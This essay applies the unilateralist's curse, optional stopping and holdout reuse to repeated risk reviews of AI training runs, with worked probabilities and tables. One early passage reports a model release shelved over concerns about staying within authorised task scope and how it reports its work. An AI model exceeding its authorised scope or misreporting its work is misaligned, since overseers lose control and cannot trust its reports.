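# Repeated risk reviews by a single developer: optional stopping and the unilateralist's curse

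## Noisy go decisions and the unilateralist's curse

In a repeated risk review, an organisation examines a dangerous action before taking it, holds off if the result is bad, and examines the same action again later. For example, a company that develops AI systems wants to start a large training run, and each month a committee estimates whether the run would do more good than harm. The committee decides against the run for eleven months, then approves it in the twelfth, and the company starts it. Nobody has learned anything new in the meantime, and the run, its safeguards and its dangers are unchanged. The committee happened to hear from more optimistic experts that month, or a test that usually finds a problem missed it. Someone who reads only the twelfth review will find a reasonable case for going ahead, but someone who has read all twelve may suspect that the company kept repeating the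 review until it got an approval by chance.

Whether that suspicion is right is largely a question of probability. The *step* is the risky action under review, here the training run. Its *true value*, V*, is its worth with all harms and benefits counted, so V* is negative for a step that does more harm than good. The reviewers do not know V* and have only an *estimate*, which equals V* plus an error. If the true value is −1 and the error is +1.3, the estimate is +0.3 and a harmful step looks mildly beneficial. These numbers have no natural unit, so it is convenient to measure them in standard deviations of the error, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical estimate misses. A true value of −1 then means a harm about as large as the reviewers' typical error, which a competent reviewer would usually, but not always, spot.

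The *bar* is the estimate that a review must exceed for the answer to be *go*, meaning that the organisation takes the step. Otherwise the answer is *no-go*, and the organisation holds off. With the bar at 0, reviewers approve any step that looks better than doing nothing. People at AI companies use the word in much the same sense. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain had at least two things in mind, whether the model stays within the scope of its authorised tasks and how it reports to the user on its work. Reducing such considerations to one number is a crude simplification, but it makes the arithmetic possible.

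A reviewer with an uncertain estimate can make two kinds of mistake. A *mistaken go* is taking a step whose true value is negative, and a *mistaken refusal* is not taking one whose true value is positive. If there is only one review and estimation errors are symmetric around zero, a reviewer who approves any step with an estimated value above 0 is as likely to approve a step worth −1 as to refuse a step worth +1.

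The symmetry disappears once a second review is possible. OpenAI can test GPT-6.1 Astra again after September's no-go, and a later review can correct that decision if it was a mistake. A later review cannot correct a mistaken go, because the company will already have carried out the training run.

### Many agents, one estimate each

The best-known analysis of this asymmetry concerns many decision-makers instead of one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols into the air. Each nation considers the idea separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead, so the planet cools anyway. When any member of a group can act alone on its own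 judgment, the group tends to take harmful steps too often. Bostrom et al. call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

Their model has N agents, each of whom wants the step to happen if and only if V* is positive. Each agent forms its own estimate, V* + d, where d is a random error independent of everybody else's, and each acts if its estimate is above 0. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x; statisticians call F the *cumulative distribution function* of the errors. An agent correctly refuses a harmful step when V* + d is not above 0, which is the same as saying that d is no larger than −V*. The probability of that is F(−V*). The world escapes the step only if all N agents refuse, and since their errors are independent, the N probabilities multiply to give F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is whatever remains:

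P(mistaken go) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose V* = −1 and the errors follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent then mistakenly chooses go only if its error exceeds +1. F(1) is 0.841, so a lone agent correctly refuses 84.1% of the time and errs 15.9% of the time. With two agents, the chance that both refuse is F(1)², or about 70.8%, so the chance of a mistaken go is 29.2%. The table gives the chance of a mistaken go for larger groups, along with the chance that the same group would miss a good step worth +1, which happens only if every member refuses.

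| Agents | Mistaken go (V* = −1) | Mistaken refusal (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82.2% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | 96.8% | under 0.001% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance of a mistaken go passes 50% with four agents. The chance is actually 49.9% with four agents and passes 50% with five. The difference doesn't affect their argument.

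The chance of a mistaken go depends heavily on how bad the step is relative to the size of the error in the reviewers' estimates. For five agents, the chance is 84.2% if the true value is −0.5 on this scale, 10.9% if it is −2, and 0.7% if it is −3. The curse can still let through very large harms. A step that could do enormous damage has a value of only −1 if the reviewers' estimates of it are rough enough, and estimates of unprecedented dangers tend to be rough.

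In the working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the probability of a mistaken go approaches 1 as the number of agents, N, grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the step's harm exceeds that limit. For example, if no agent ever overestimates a step's value by more than 0.9, no number of agents will produce a mistaken go on a step worth −1. The normal distribution has no such limit, and it is hard to think of a real review process for which one could name a limit with confidence.

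### Good intentions and unbiased estimates

Every agent in the model acts for the common good, and they differ only in what they think the step would contribute to it. The result holds even when their estimates are unbiased. In the worked example, the errors are symmetric around zero, so an agent is as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it, and the estimates are correct on average.

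The group's decision depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. With five agents and standard normal errors, it is on average about 1.16 above the true value, so the highest estimate for a step worth −1 is on average above the threshold of 0. In auctions the same effect is called the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so tends to overpay. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the unilateralist's curse as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, so long as the voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong. When one favourable opinion is enough for the group to act, adding more independent judges makes it less reliable about harmful steps.

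Bias is a separate problem that can add to this one. Even a single optimistic agent will approve bad steps. Pessimism helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose each agent undervalues every step by 1 on average, so a step worth −1 typically looks like −2. A single agent then makes a mistaken go decision only 2.3% of the time, but in a group of twenty such agents, at least one does so 37% of the time. According to the working paper, if the tail of the error distribution allows a mistaken go, the probability of one grows with the number of agents, whatever the average agent thinks.

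Extra agents can also help, by taking good steps that a single agent would have missed. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) analyzed this trade-off three decades earlier in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, which is about how firms and economies choose projects. They compare a *polyarchy*, in which a project that one person rejects goes to another who may still accept it, with a *hierarchy*, in which every level has to approve. Polyarchies accept more bad projects, while hierarchies reject more good ones. Which does better depends on how common good projects are, how much they gain, and how much bad projects lose.

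In the table's example, if steps worth +1 and steps worth −1 are equally common, adding a second agent makes no difference on average, because it raises the chance of a mistaken go by about 13 percentage points and lowers the chance of a mistaken refusal by the same amount. A third agent raises the chance of a mistaken go by another 11 points and lowers the chance of a mistaken refusal by only 2. By the fifth agent, a good step is already nearly certain to go ahead, so each further agent mostly adds to the chance of a mistaken go. Agents can compensate by setting a higher bar for going ahead, but only if they take into account that others hold the same choice.

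### How final a go has to be

In the model, a go is final in the sense that no further decision about the step follows it, though its consequences may be partly reversible. Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse is stronger for irreversible steps but still applies in a milder form to others, because undoing a mistake takes resources and the damage may be done before anybody notices it. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, reportedly believing that a few could do little harm. Many people could have introduced rabbits before him, but their restraint made no difference once he had done it, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

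Some apparent go decisions are not final. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it applies everywhere. His example is a researcher who finds a promising anti-malaria molecule by computer screening, along with a warning of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, even though many competitors are also screening molecules and the setting looks like a textbook case of the curse. Several later stages of drug development exist to find side effects, so a mistake at the first stage does little harm. In the terms used here, the step is giving the drug to patients, and sending the molecule forward hardly counts as one. Armstrong thinks that institutions contain the curse in this way in much of ordinary life. His exceptions are rare but extreme disasters, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies,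 and in 2016 he said that future artificial intelligence fell under all three.

His objection is a good one, and it gives a practical way to judge whether the arithmetic above applies to a particular review. If a favourable answer only sends the matter to another body that does its own checking and can still say no, the arithmetic overstates the danger. If a favourable answer starts the training run or releases the model to customers, the arithmetic applies roughly as it stands.

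### What people do in practice

The agents in the model are naive: they act on their own estimates without considering what it means that nobody else has acted. Real people might take this into account. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. The experiments included scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers, and games that laypeople played for money. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of one of the games, describes the rules. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one player chooses B, in which case everyone gets B. Each player privately receives a hint pointing to one of the boxes and is told the hint's strength, which is the percentage chance that it is right, drawn at random from 51 to 100.

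A player acting alone should follow the hint, however weak, and will then wrongly open B in about a quarter of the rounds in which the prize is in A. If five players all reason this way, the group wrongly opens B in about three quarters of those rounds.

Lewis and colleagues found that people often act when they estimate that acting is only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more, and that on the whole they act alone too often. They also found that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome and sometimes decline to act even when acting looks right. This aversion reduces the excess when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high. A developer deciding about its own training run is in a similar position, which is mildly reassuring. But the danger in these studies came from what other people might believe, and a developer deciding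 alone may not see that it faces a related danger of its own.

Sah and Stiglitz model something close to that danger. Their reviewers judge in turn, with the second seeing only the projects that the first rejected. As the number of reviewers grows, the probability that at least one accepts any given project, good or bad, approaches one. However, each review in their model belongs to a different person, whereas the company in the opening example has a single committee that knows what it decided in previous months. The company also has no rival who might act first. How much of the curse remains when one actor makes all N estimates at different times?

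## One actor who reviews the same step repeatedly

All of it remains, if five things are true of the reviews:

1. A go ends the process. Once the company has started the training run, no later review can take the decision back.
2. Every no-go leads to another review.
3. Each review has a *fresh error*, meaning an error unrelated to the errors in earlier reviews.
4. The reviewers judge each review on its own, always against the same bar.
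5. The true value of the step stays the same from one review to the next.

The committee in the opening example comes close to this, since its estimate rises and falls from month to month although nothing about the run has changed. Real reviews also contain *shared error*, which is the same every time, such as a wrong assumption that every reviewer makes. And real companies often alter a step between reviews. Shared error and these alterations both change the result, but their effects are easier to see once the simple case is clear.

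The fourth premise looks the least plausible, because it requires a committee to ignore its own records. A *memoryless reviewer* gives earlier reviews no weight. Respectable habits can lead people to do this. A new chair may want to reconsider the matter from scratch, or a committee may ask whether the evidence in front of it is good enough and so consider only the latest evidence. Some factories do this as a formal procedure. After an inspector rejects a batch of goods, the producer may resubmit it, and the inspector takes a new sample and disregards the old one. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) models a similar case in academic publishing, in which authors don't change their opinion of their own paper when a conference rejects it. Such an author either goes straight to a safe alternative or keeps submitting until the conference accepts the paper or forbids another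 attempt.

### Twelve reviews of a harmful step

In the twelve-review example, the committee reviews the training run once a month for a year. The run has a true value of −1, the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, and the bar is at 0.

Let p be the chance that a single review of this harmful step ends in go, which is 15.9%, as for a lone agent. The company avoids the step through n reviews only if all n end in no-go, and because the errors are fresh, the chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The remainder is the chance that the company has gone ahead by then:

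P(mistaken go within n reviews) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

After four reviews the chance is 49.9%, and after twelve it is 87.4%. If the committee continues for a second year, the chance rises to 98.4%.

This is the formula for the unilateralist's curse with n reviews in place of N agents. Bostrom and colleagues consider only agents who each decide once, but their algebra requires only that the errors are independent and that one favourable estimate is enough to go ahead. The estimates can therefore come from the same person at different times.

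An earlier economics paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), derives the same probability of acceptance for a chain of successive reviewers in which no reviewer sees the same project twice. *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints* (Jehiel and Steiner, 2019) studies a single reviewer who can run the same noisy test as often as she likes but remembers only the latest result. The twelve-review example combines these ideas and applies them to a risk review.

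Let m be the average number of reviews the committee holds if it continues until a mistaken go, counting the review that ends in go. The first review ends in no-go with probability 1 − p, and the committee can then expect to hold another m reviews. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p, or 6.3 reviews in the example. If the committee holds at most twelve reviews, the average is 5.5, by a formula that Sah and Stiglitz also give: [1 − (1 − p)^n]/p, where n is the maximum number of reviews.

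Although approval takes 6.3 months on average, the most likely single month is the first, because approval in any later month requires a refusal in every month before it. For a step worth −1, the opening example of eleven refusals followed by approval in the twelfth month has a probability of only 2.4%. Most companies in that position would have gone ahead sooner, and an observer would see a shorter and less suspicious record.

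How fast the risk grows depends on how harmful the step is and how often the committee meets. The table shows the chance that the committee mistakenly decides to go ahead within one year.

| True value | One review | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Mean wait (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 77.1% | 98.8% | over 99.9% | 3.2 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 49.9% | 87.4% | over 99.9% | 6.3 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 24.1% | 69.8% | 44 |
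| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 6.8% | 741 |

In the bottom row, the harm is three times the size of the reviewers' typical error. Reviewers will nearly always spot a harm that large, and even after a year of monthly reviews the company has probably not gone ahead. But the chance that it has gone ahead has grown from about 1 in 741 to about 1 in 62, because twelve reviews multiply the risk by almost twelve when p is small. Anyone who certifies that a review process has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting a disaster through should say whether that figure is for one review or for all the reviews the company might hold.

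The second row contains the most practical result. A company that moves from monthly to quarterly reviews lowers its one-year chance of a mistaken go from 87.4% to 49.9%, without improving any of the reviews. Because the company hasn't started, an extra review can only change a no-go into a go, so for a harmful step each one is another chance to make the mistake. Frequent review would be diligent if a review could also stop something already under way.

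Meeting less often delays good steps, but not by much. A step worth +1 passes its first review 84.1% of the time and needs 1.19 reviews on average. Counting from the first review, the average delay is about six days if the committee meets monthly and seventeen days if it meets quarterly. The delay is longer for steps whose value is closer to 0, since reviewers refuse those more often, but delaying a step also matters less when it is worth little. A company that loses a lot from each month of waiting might still prefer monthly meetings, even though they give bad steps more chances to be approved.

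### The bar on paper and the bar in effect

A conference sets a threshold for acceptance, but authors resubmit rejected papers, so the papers that eventually get in meet a different threshold. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* calls the difference between these two thresholds the *resubmission gap*.

If the committee reviews a step once with the bar at 0, it has an even chance of approving a step whose true value is 0. With twelve reviews, the value at which approval becomes an even chance falls to −1.59. (For the probability of twelve refusals to be one half, each refusal must have probability 0.5^(1/12), or 94.4%, and a normal error stays below 1.59 that often.) The company's written policy still sets the bar at 0, and the committee applies it faithfully in every review, but over the year the company is more likely than not to take any given step whose true value is above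 −1.59.

All this assumes that every no-go leads to another review. A company might instead drop some proposals for good after a refusal. Jehiel and Steiner's model covers this case, because their decision-maker can choose how often to accept each kind of result and how often to discard it and test again. Suppose she always accepts a go and accepts a no-go with probability b. In any one round she then either ends with go, which has probability p, or ends with no-go, which has probability b(1 − p), or starts again. The rounds in which she starts again leave her where she was, so only the proportion between the two endings matters:

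P(go in the end) = p / (p + b(1 − p))

If she accepts every no-go, b is 1 and the formula gives p, the chance of a go from a single review. If she accepts none, b is 0 and the formula gives 1, whatever p is. A bad step then takes longer to get through than a good one, but both get through. With b at one in ten, a step worth −1 ends in go 65.3% of the time instead of always, and a step worth +1 still ends in go 98.1% of the time. A modest chance that she accepts a refusal as final removes much of the danger from bad steps and blocks few good ones. The certainty of an eventual mistake depends on the word "every" in the second premise, and a committee that sometimes accepts a no-go as final doesn't satisfy that premise.

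### What the committee knows about its own past

The single actor differs from the many agents in one way that should help it. It can look up what happened before.

Bostrom and colleagues note that a perfectly rational agent acting in isolation would ask what the step is worth on the assumption that its own estimate is the most favourable and everyone else has decided against it. To do this, it usually has to know or estimate how many other agents there are. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an essay that applies voting theory to the curse, shows how this reasoning can become circular. Suppose a scientist is deciding whether to publish a possibly dangerous paper that several colleagues could also publish. Her choice makes a difference only if all the others stay silent. If they do, they presumably think publication would be harmful, so she should stay silent too. But the others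 may have reasoned the same way and stayed silent regardless of what they think. She can then infer nothing from their silence and is left with her own opinion, which was to publish. The essay resolves this with an equilibrium in which scientists with a favourable impression publish with some probability below 1.

The committee already knows how many reviews it has held and how each one came out. It also knows that each refusal was sincere, since a reviewer with no memory of earlier reviews would have approved the run if the estimate had allowed it. In the essay's simplest setting, a step is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose each review is right three times in four, independently of the others. One favourable review then makes it 75% likely that the step is good. That probability falls to 25% if two unfavourable reviews came first, and to about 1 in 59,000 if eleven did. If the reviews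 shared errors, the earlier refusals would still lower the probability, but by much less, because eleven reviews that rest on the same wrong assumption provide much less evidence than eleven independent ones.

A committee that acts only on its latest estimate has less excuse than the people Lewis and colleagues studied, because it has the missing information in its own records. In the twelve-review example, when approval comes in the twelfth month, the eleven earlier estimates average −1.29 and all twelve average about −1.14, which would indicate to anyone who calculated it that the step is harmful.

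The other difference is that, to someone who sees only the approving estimate, an approval in the twelfth month looks the same on average as one in the first. A review of a step worth −1 ends in go only if its error is above +1. Normal errors above +1 average 1.53, so the approving estimate averages +0.53. The month doesn't change this average because fresh errors don't depend on how many refusals came before.

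With simultaneous agents, the corresponding number keeps growing with the number of agents. When at least one agent favours a step worth −1, the highest estimate averages +0.75 with twelve agents, +0.90 with twenty and +1.51 with a hundred. An observer may grow suspicious of a very high estimate. The committee stops at the first estimate over the bar, so it never goes on to collect the very high ones.

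A board of directors that receives only the approving review therefore cannot tell from the size of the estimate whether the review was the first or the fortieth. It will see a moderately favourable number with a reasonable case behind it. The size of the estimate is weak evidence of whether the step is good. Approving estimates average +1.29 for a step worth +1, so a narrow pass is more typical of bad steps than of good ones. But estimates for good and bad steps overlap too much to settle any single case. The number of earlier refusals, which has to come from the record, is far more informative.

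### Good steps that a later review rescues

The discussion so far has considered only harmful steps, which biases it against repeated review. Reviewers also refuse good steps by mistake, and another review can correct those refusals, whereas a ban on second reviews would leave them all in place.

Whether the rescues make up for the harm depends on which steps come up for review. Suppose their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Good and harmful steps are then equally common, and most are only moderately good or bad compared with the reviewers' errors. The company reviews each step up to n times and goes ahead at the first positive estimate. The last column of the table shows the average over all steps, counting each step at its true value if the company takes it and at 0 if it never does.

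| Reviews allowed | Share of all steps taken | Share of harmful steps taken | Share of good steps missed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.282 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 0.282 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 53.1% | 3.1% | 0.257 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 67.2% | 0.5% | 0.211 |
| 12 | 92.3% | 84.6% | under 0.01% | 0.128 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 98.0% | under 0.01% | 0.025 |

A company that knew every true value would take exactly the good steps and average 0.399. A company that relies on one noisy review averages about 71% of that, and one that reviews each step twelve times averages less than a third of it.

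With n reviews, the company takes n/(n + 1) of all steps, which gives the first column of percentages. It refuses a step n times only if −V* is at least as large as each of the n errors. Under the assumptions here, −V* and the n errors are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest.

The payoffs take a little more work. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A step of value V goes untaken through n reviews with probability Φ(−V)^n, so the average payoff is the mean of V × (1 − Φ(−V)^n). Integration by parts turns this into

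average payoff = n/(2√π) × the mean of Φ(W)^(n−1)

where W is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2. For one review the mean is 1, and the payoff is 1/(2√π), or 0.282. For two reviews the mean is exactly one half, because W is as likely to be above 0 as below it by any given amount, and the half cancels the 2 in front. From the third review onwards, the mean falls faster than n rises.

A second review makes no difference on average if good and harmful steps are equally common and the errors are symmetric. Sah and Stiglitz pointed out in their 1985 paper that when two tests of a project agree, the decision is clear, and the open question is what to do when they disagree. A second review changes the outcome only when the first resulted in a no-go and the second results in a go. Under these conditions, the expected value of a step with one result each way is 0, because the company gains on some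 of these steps and loses just as much on others.

A third review changes the outcome only if it approves a step that the first two refused, and then the votes are two to one against. Steps that the company first approves in the third review are worth −0.30 on average, compared with −0.64 for the fifth and −1.16 for the twelfth. The early reviews have already approved nearly all the good steps, so those left for later reviews are mostly bad. The defender's argument is therefore right only about the first rescue or two.

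If the company never stops reviewing, every step eventually gets a favourable estimate, because a normally distributed error has no upper limit. The company then takes every step, so its average payoff is the average value of all steps, which we assumed above to be 0. Approving everything on the first day would have given the same payoff without the cost of the reviews. If the average step were worth −0.5, endless review would give an average payoff of −0.5, whereas refusing every step would give 0.

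These numbers depend on good and harmful steps being equally common. The defender may object that most steps a company seriously considers are good, which would strengthen the case for repetition. Sah and Stiglitz show in the 1988 paper that the best number of reviewers in such a chain is larger when the projects on offer are better and when each evaluation costs less. If steps are worth either +1 or −1, nine in ten are good, and reviews are free, their formula gives an average of 0.74 per step for a single review. That is worse than the 0.80 from approving everything without review, because a single review rejects too many good steps. Three reviews give the best result, 0.86, and even twelve give 0.81, so in this case the defender is right that many reviews are better than one.

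But the best number of reviews is still small. If ninety-nine steps in a hundred are good, it is four. If only one in four is good, the first review yields 0.09, a second reduces that to 0.02, and a third turns it into a loss. A developer that is confident about its projects in general has a reason to review a refused step once or twice more, but not to keep reviewing it until it passes. The more often a step has been refused, the less that general confidence applies to it.

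Jehiel and Steiner ask the related question of which results are worth retesting. They consider an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, paying 1 if it is good and losing 2 if it is bad. A test is right nine times in ten. An investor who tests once and follows the result makes 0.35 on average. She does better to retest a favourable result, because a second favourable result leaves her decision unchanged, while an unfavourable one returns the odds to even, at which the investment loses money on average. She has no reason to retest an unfavourable result. In their general solution, applied to these numbers, a memoryless investor accepts every unfavourable result and retests about 35% of the favourable ones, which raises her average only slightly, to 0.36. An investor who, like the committee, accepts every favourable result and retests every unfavourable one always invests in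 the end and loses 0.50 on average.

In their model, retesting refusals is the better habit when investing looks attractive enough before testing, as in the case where nine steps in ten are good. Even then, a memoryless investor should usually let some refusals stand. With a test this accurate, retesting every refusal without limit is best only if the expected gain from good investments is at least 81 times the expected loss from bad ones. At that ratio, no single result could make her want to refuse, so she could invest without testing.

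## When a new review brings real news

If an investor repeats the same test on the same investment, the result can change only by chance. When companies run a second risk review, they usually say that something is different now, and sometimes it is. After a no-go, the committee might reread the same file with different members or in a different mood, which mostly repeats the old errors. It might receive new evidence about an unchanged system, which repeats some of them. Or engineers might have altered the system to remove whatever the committee objected to, which can change the true value itself. In the twelve-review example, every review has entirely new errors and the step never changes, so the example doesn't exactly match any of these cases.

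### Errors that every review repeats

Whether reviews share an error or each make a fresh one depends on which parts of the review the company does again. Suppose testers send a model 200 dangerous requests and it refuses nearly all of them. The committee's favourable estimate could still be wrong because the requests happened to be easy to refuse, because the committee read the results too generously that day, or because it wrongly assumed that a model that refuses testers will refuse determined criminals. If the committee rereads the file a month later, only the generosity of its reading can change. If the testers also write 200 new requests, the difficulty of the requests can change too, but the assumption about criminals stays the same.

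Let ρ be the shared part of the error, as a proportion of its variance. If the whole error has standard deviation 1, each review's error is √ρ·Z + √(1 − ρ)·E, where Z is one standard normal draw that all the reviews have in common and E is a new draw for each review. ρ is then also the correlation between the errors of any two reviews. For a given Z the reviews are independent, and each ends in no-go if E is no larger than (−V* − √ρ·Z)/√(1 − ρ). The chance of n refusals in a row is the probability of that, raised to the power n and averaged over Z:

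P(mistaken go within n reviews) = 1 − the mean of Φ((−V* − √ρ·Z)/√(1 − ρ))^n

In the twelve-review example with ρ = 0.5, the expression inside Φ simplifies to √2 − Z. The mean of Φ(√2 − Z)¹² is 0.429, so the chance of a mistaken go within the year is 57.1%. With no shared error, the chance is 87.4%, as before. If the error is wholly shared, every review has the same outcome, and the chance stays at 15.9% however often the committee meets.

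The last column of the table shows a different procedure, in which the company holds all twelve reviews and then decides once, using the average of their estimates (the *pooled estimate*).

| Correlation | Quarterly, first go counts | Monthly, first go counts | Weekly, first go counts | One decision on the average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 87.4% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 43.7% | 71.7% | 93.8% | 3.7% |
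| 0.5 | 37.3% | 57.1% | 77.9% | 8.7% |
| 0.75 | 30.1% | 41.9% | 55.8% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Shared error slows the accumulation of risk, but the risk still grows with every review as long as some of the error is fresh. As reviews accumulate, whether a harmful step gets approved depends mostly on the shared error. Take ρ = 0.5 again. If the shared error is one standard deviation on the optimistic side, the average estimate for a step worth −1 is −0.29. Each review then has a 34% chance of approving the step, and the chance that at least one of twelve reviews approves it is 99.3%. If the shared error is equally far on the pessimistic side, the chance over twelve reviews is only 9.1%.

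Averaging doesn't remove shared error either. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. For n sources whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another, that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Twelve reviews with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.85 independent reviews, and adding more can never raise that above 2. Bostrom and colleagues similarly expect majority votes to reduce systematic bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. One company's committee, with the same staff, tests and theory of what could go wrong, is less likely to meet that condition than twenty nations are.

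The committee also can't detect the shared error by comparing its reviews. Repeating a review of an unchanged system, for example by running the same evaluation twice, shows how large the fresh error is. The shared error moves all the estimates together without changing their spread, so close agreement among twelve estimates doesn't rule out a false assumption that all twelve share. To find such an error, the committee needs a method that doesn't use the assumption, or experience of what happens after a go decision.

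The top row of the table contains both the worst number and the best one. The effect of a truly independent second opinion on the company's safety therefore depends on whether the company combines it with the old opinion or uses it as a replacement.

### A pass after a fix

Usually the company will say that it has fixed the problem. This is the best reason for a second review, but also the easiest to claim. If the problem has been fixed, the true value of the step has changed, and the earlier refusals are evidence about a system that no longer exists.

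Suppose a company reviews 100 systems, of which 50 are worth +1 and 50 are worth −1, and each review's estimate has a new, independent error with standard deviation 1. The company refuses 50 systems, about 42 harmful and 8 good. Engineers then work on all 50, but their fix does nothing. On the retest, about 13 of the 50 pass, half of them harmful, and the average estimate for the 50 rises from −1.17 to −0.68. Comparing the results before and after would make it look as if the fix had repaired a quarter of the failures.

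Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The company retests only the systems that failed, and a disproportionate number of those had bad luck the first time. Their luck on the retest is average, so their average score rises. The systems that passed would score lower, on average, if the company retested them too.

Half of the thirteen new passes are harmful systems, compared with 16% of the systems that passed the first time. A fix that works lowers the harmful share. If it turns half of the refused harmful systems into good ones and leaves the good ones unchanged, about 28 systems pass the retest and 12% of those are harmful. If it works on only 10% of the refused harmful systems, 37% of the passes are harmful. In this example, the fix must work on about 40% of them for a pass on the retest to be as trustworthy as a first-time pass.

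So the company needs to know how well the fix works, and a single pass is little evidence of that. It could retest some of the failed systems without altering them. In the example, 27% of the unaltered systems would pass, against 55% of those that received the fix that works half the time, so the fix accounts for only the difference of 28 percentage points. A company with just one system can test the old and new versions side by side, several times each. This takes more tests than checking the new version alone, and I suspect it would undercut quite a few claims that a fix worked.

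### Repeated fixing against the same test

A useless fix can also pass without luck. Suppose the model gave harmful answers to ten of the 200 dangerous requests, and engineers train it to refuse those ten. The model now passes and would pass again if retested, but its result on the 200 requests is no longer good evidence about how it would respond to the other requests people might send.

In machine learning the usual protection is a *holdout*, a set of data that developers keep out of training and use only to check the finished model. The check is trustworthy because nobody used those data to build the model, which is no longer true once developers revise the model in response to the result. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping the holdout in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Otherwise, developers who choose the model with the fewest errors on the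 holdout will underestimate how many errors it makes on new data, sometimes by a lot.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, showed how large the effect can get. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label. All the values were random, so no method could predict the labels better than a coin flip. Their simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout, and combined 500 of them into one predictor. The predictor scored more than 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. On 10,000 new records, a coin-flip predictor would typically score within about half a percentage point of 50%, so ordinary luck cannot explain the thirteen-point gap. Each attribute passed the holdout check partly by coincidence,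 and combining 500 of them added those small coincidences together.

Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst may do anything with the training data. When she wants to check a result, the algorithm compares the training value with the holdout value. If the two are close, it returns the training value, so she learns only that her result held up on the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added. In the coin-flip experiment, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues write that the only safe approach known until then was to collect a new holdout each time. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* explains that this requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to the number of questions the analyst asks.

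Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for competitions in which entrants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, an entrant can see at most about a hundred improvements, however many times she submits, which limits what she can learn about the test. Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard by submitting random answers, keeping those that scored better than chance, and taking a majority vote among them. The combined answers got an impressive score even though they were still guesses. Under this attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it is ten times as large after 10,000 submissions as after 100.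 Over the same range, the guaranteed limit on the Ladder's error rises by at most about a quarter.

### How much reuse matters in practice

These are worst cases, and ordinary developers do much less damage. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to competitions run by the company Kaggle, where comparison with unused data frequently revealed significant overfitting. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) reports that a later analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting. Researchers have also rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models scored lower on the new images, by 11–14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes the drops largely to differences between the old and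 new images. Models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one.

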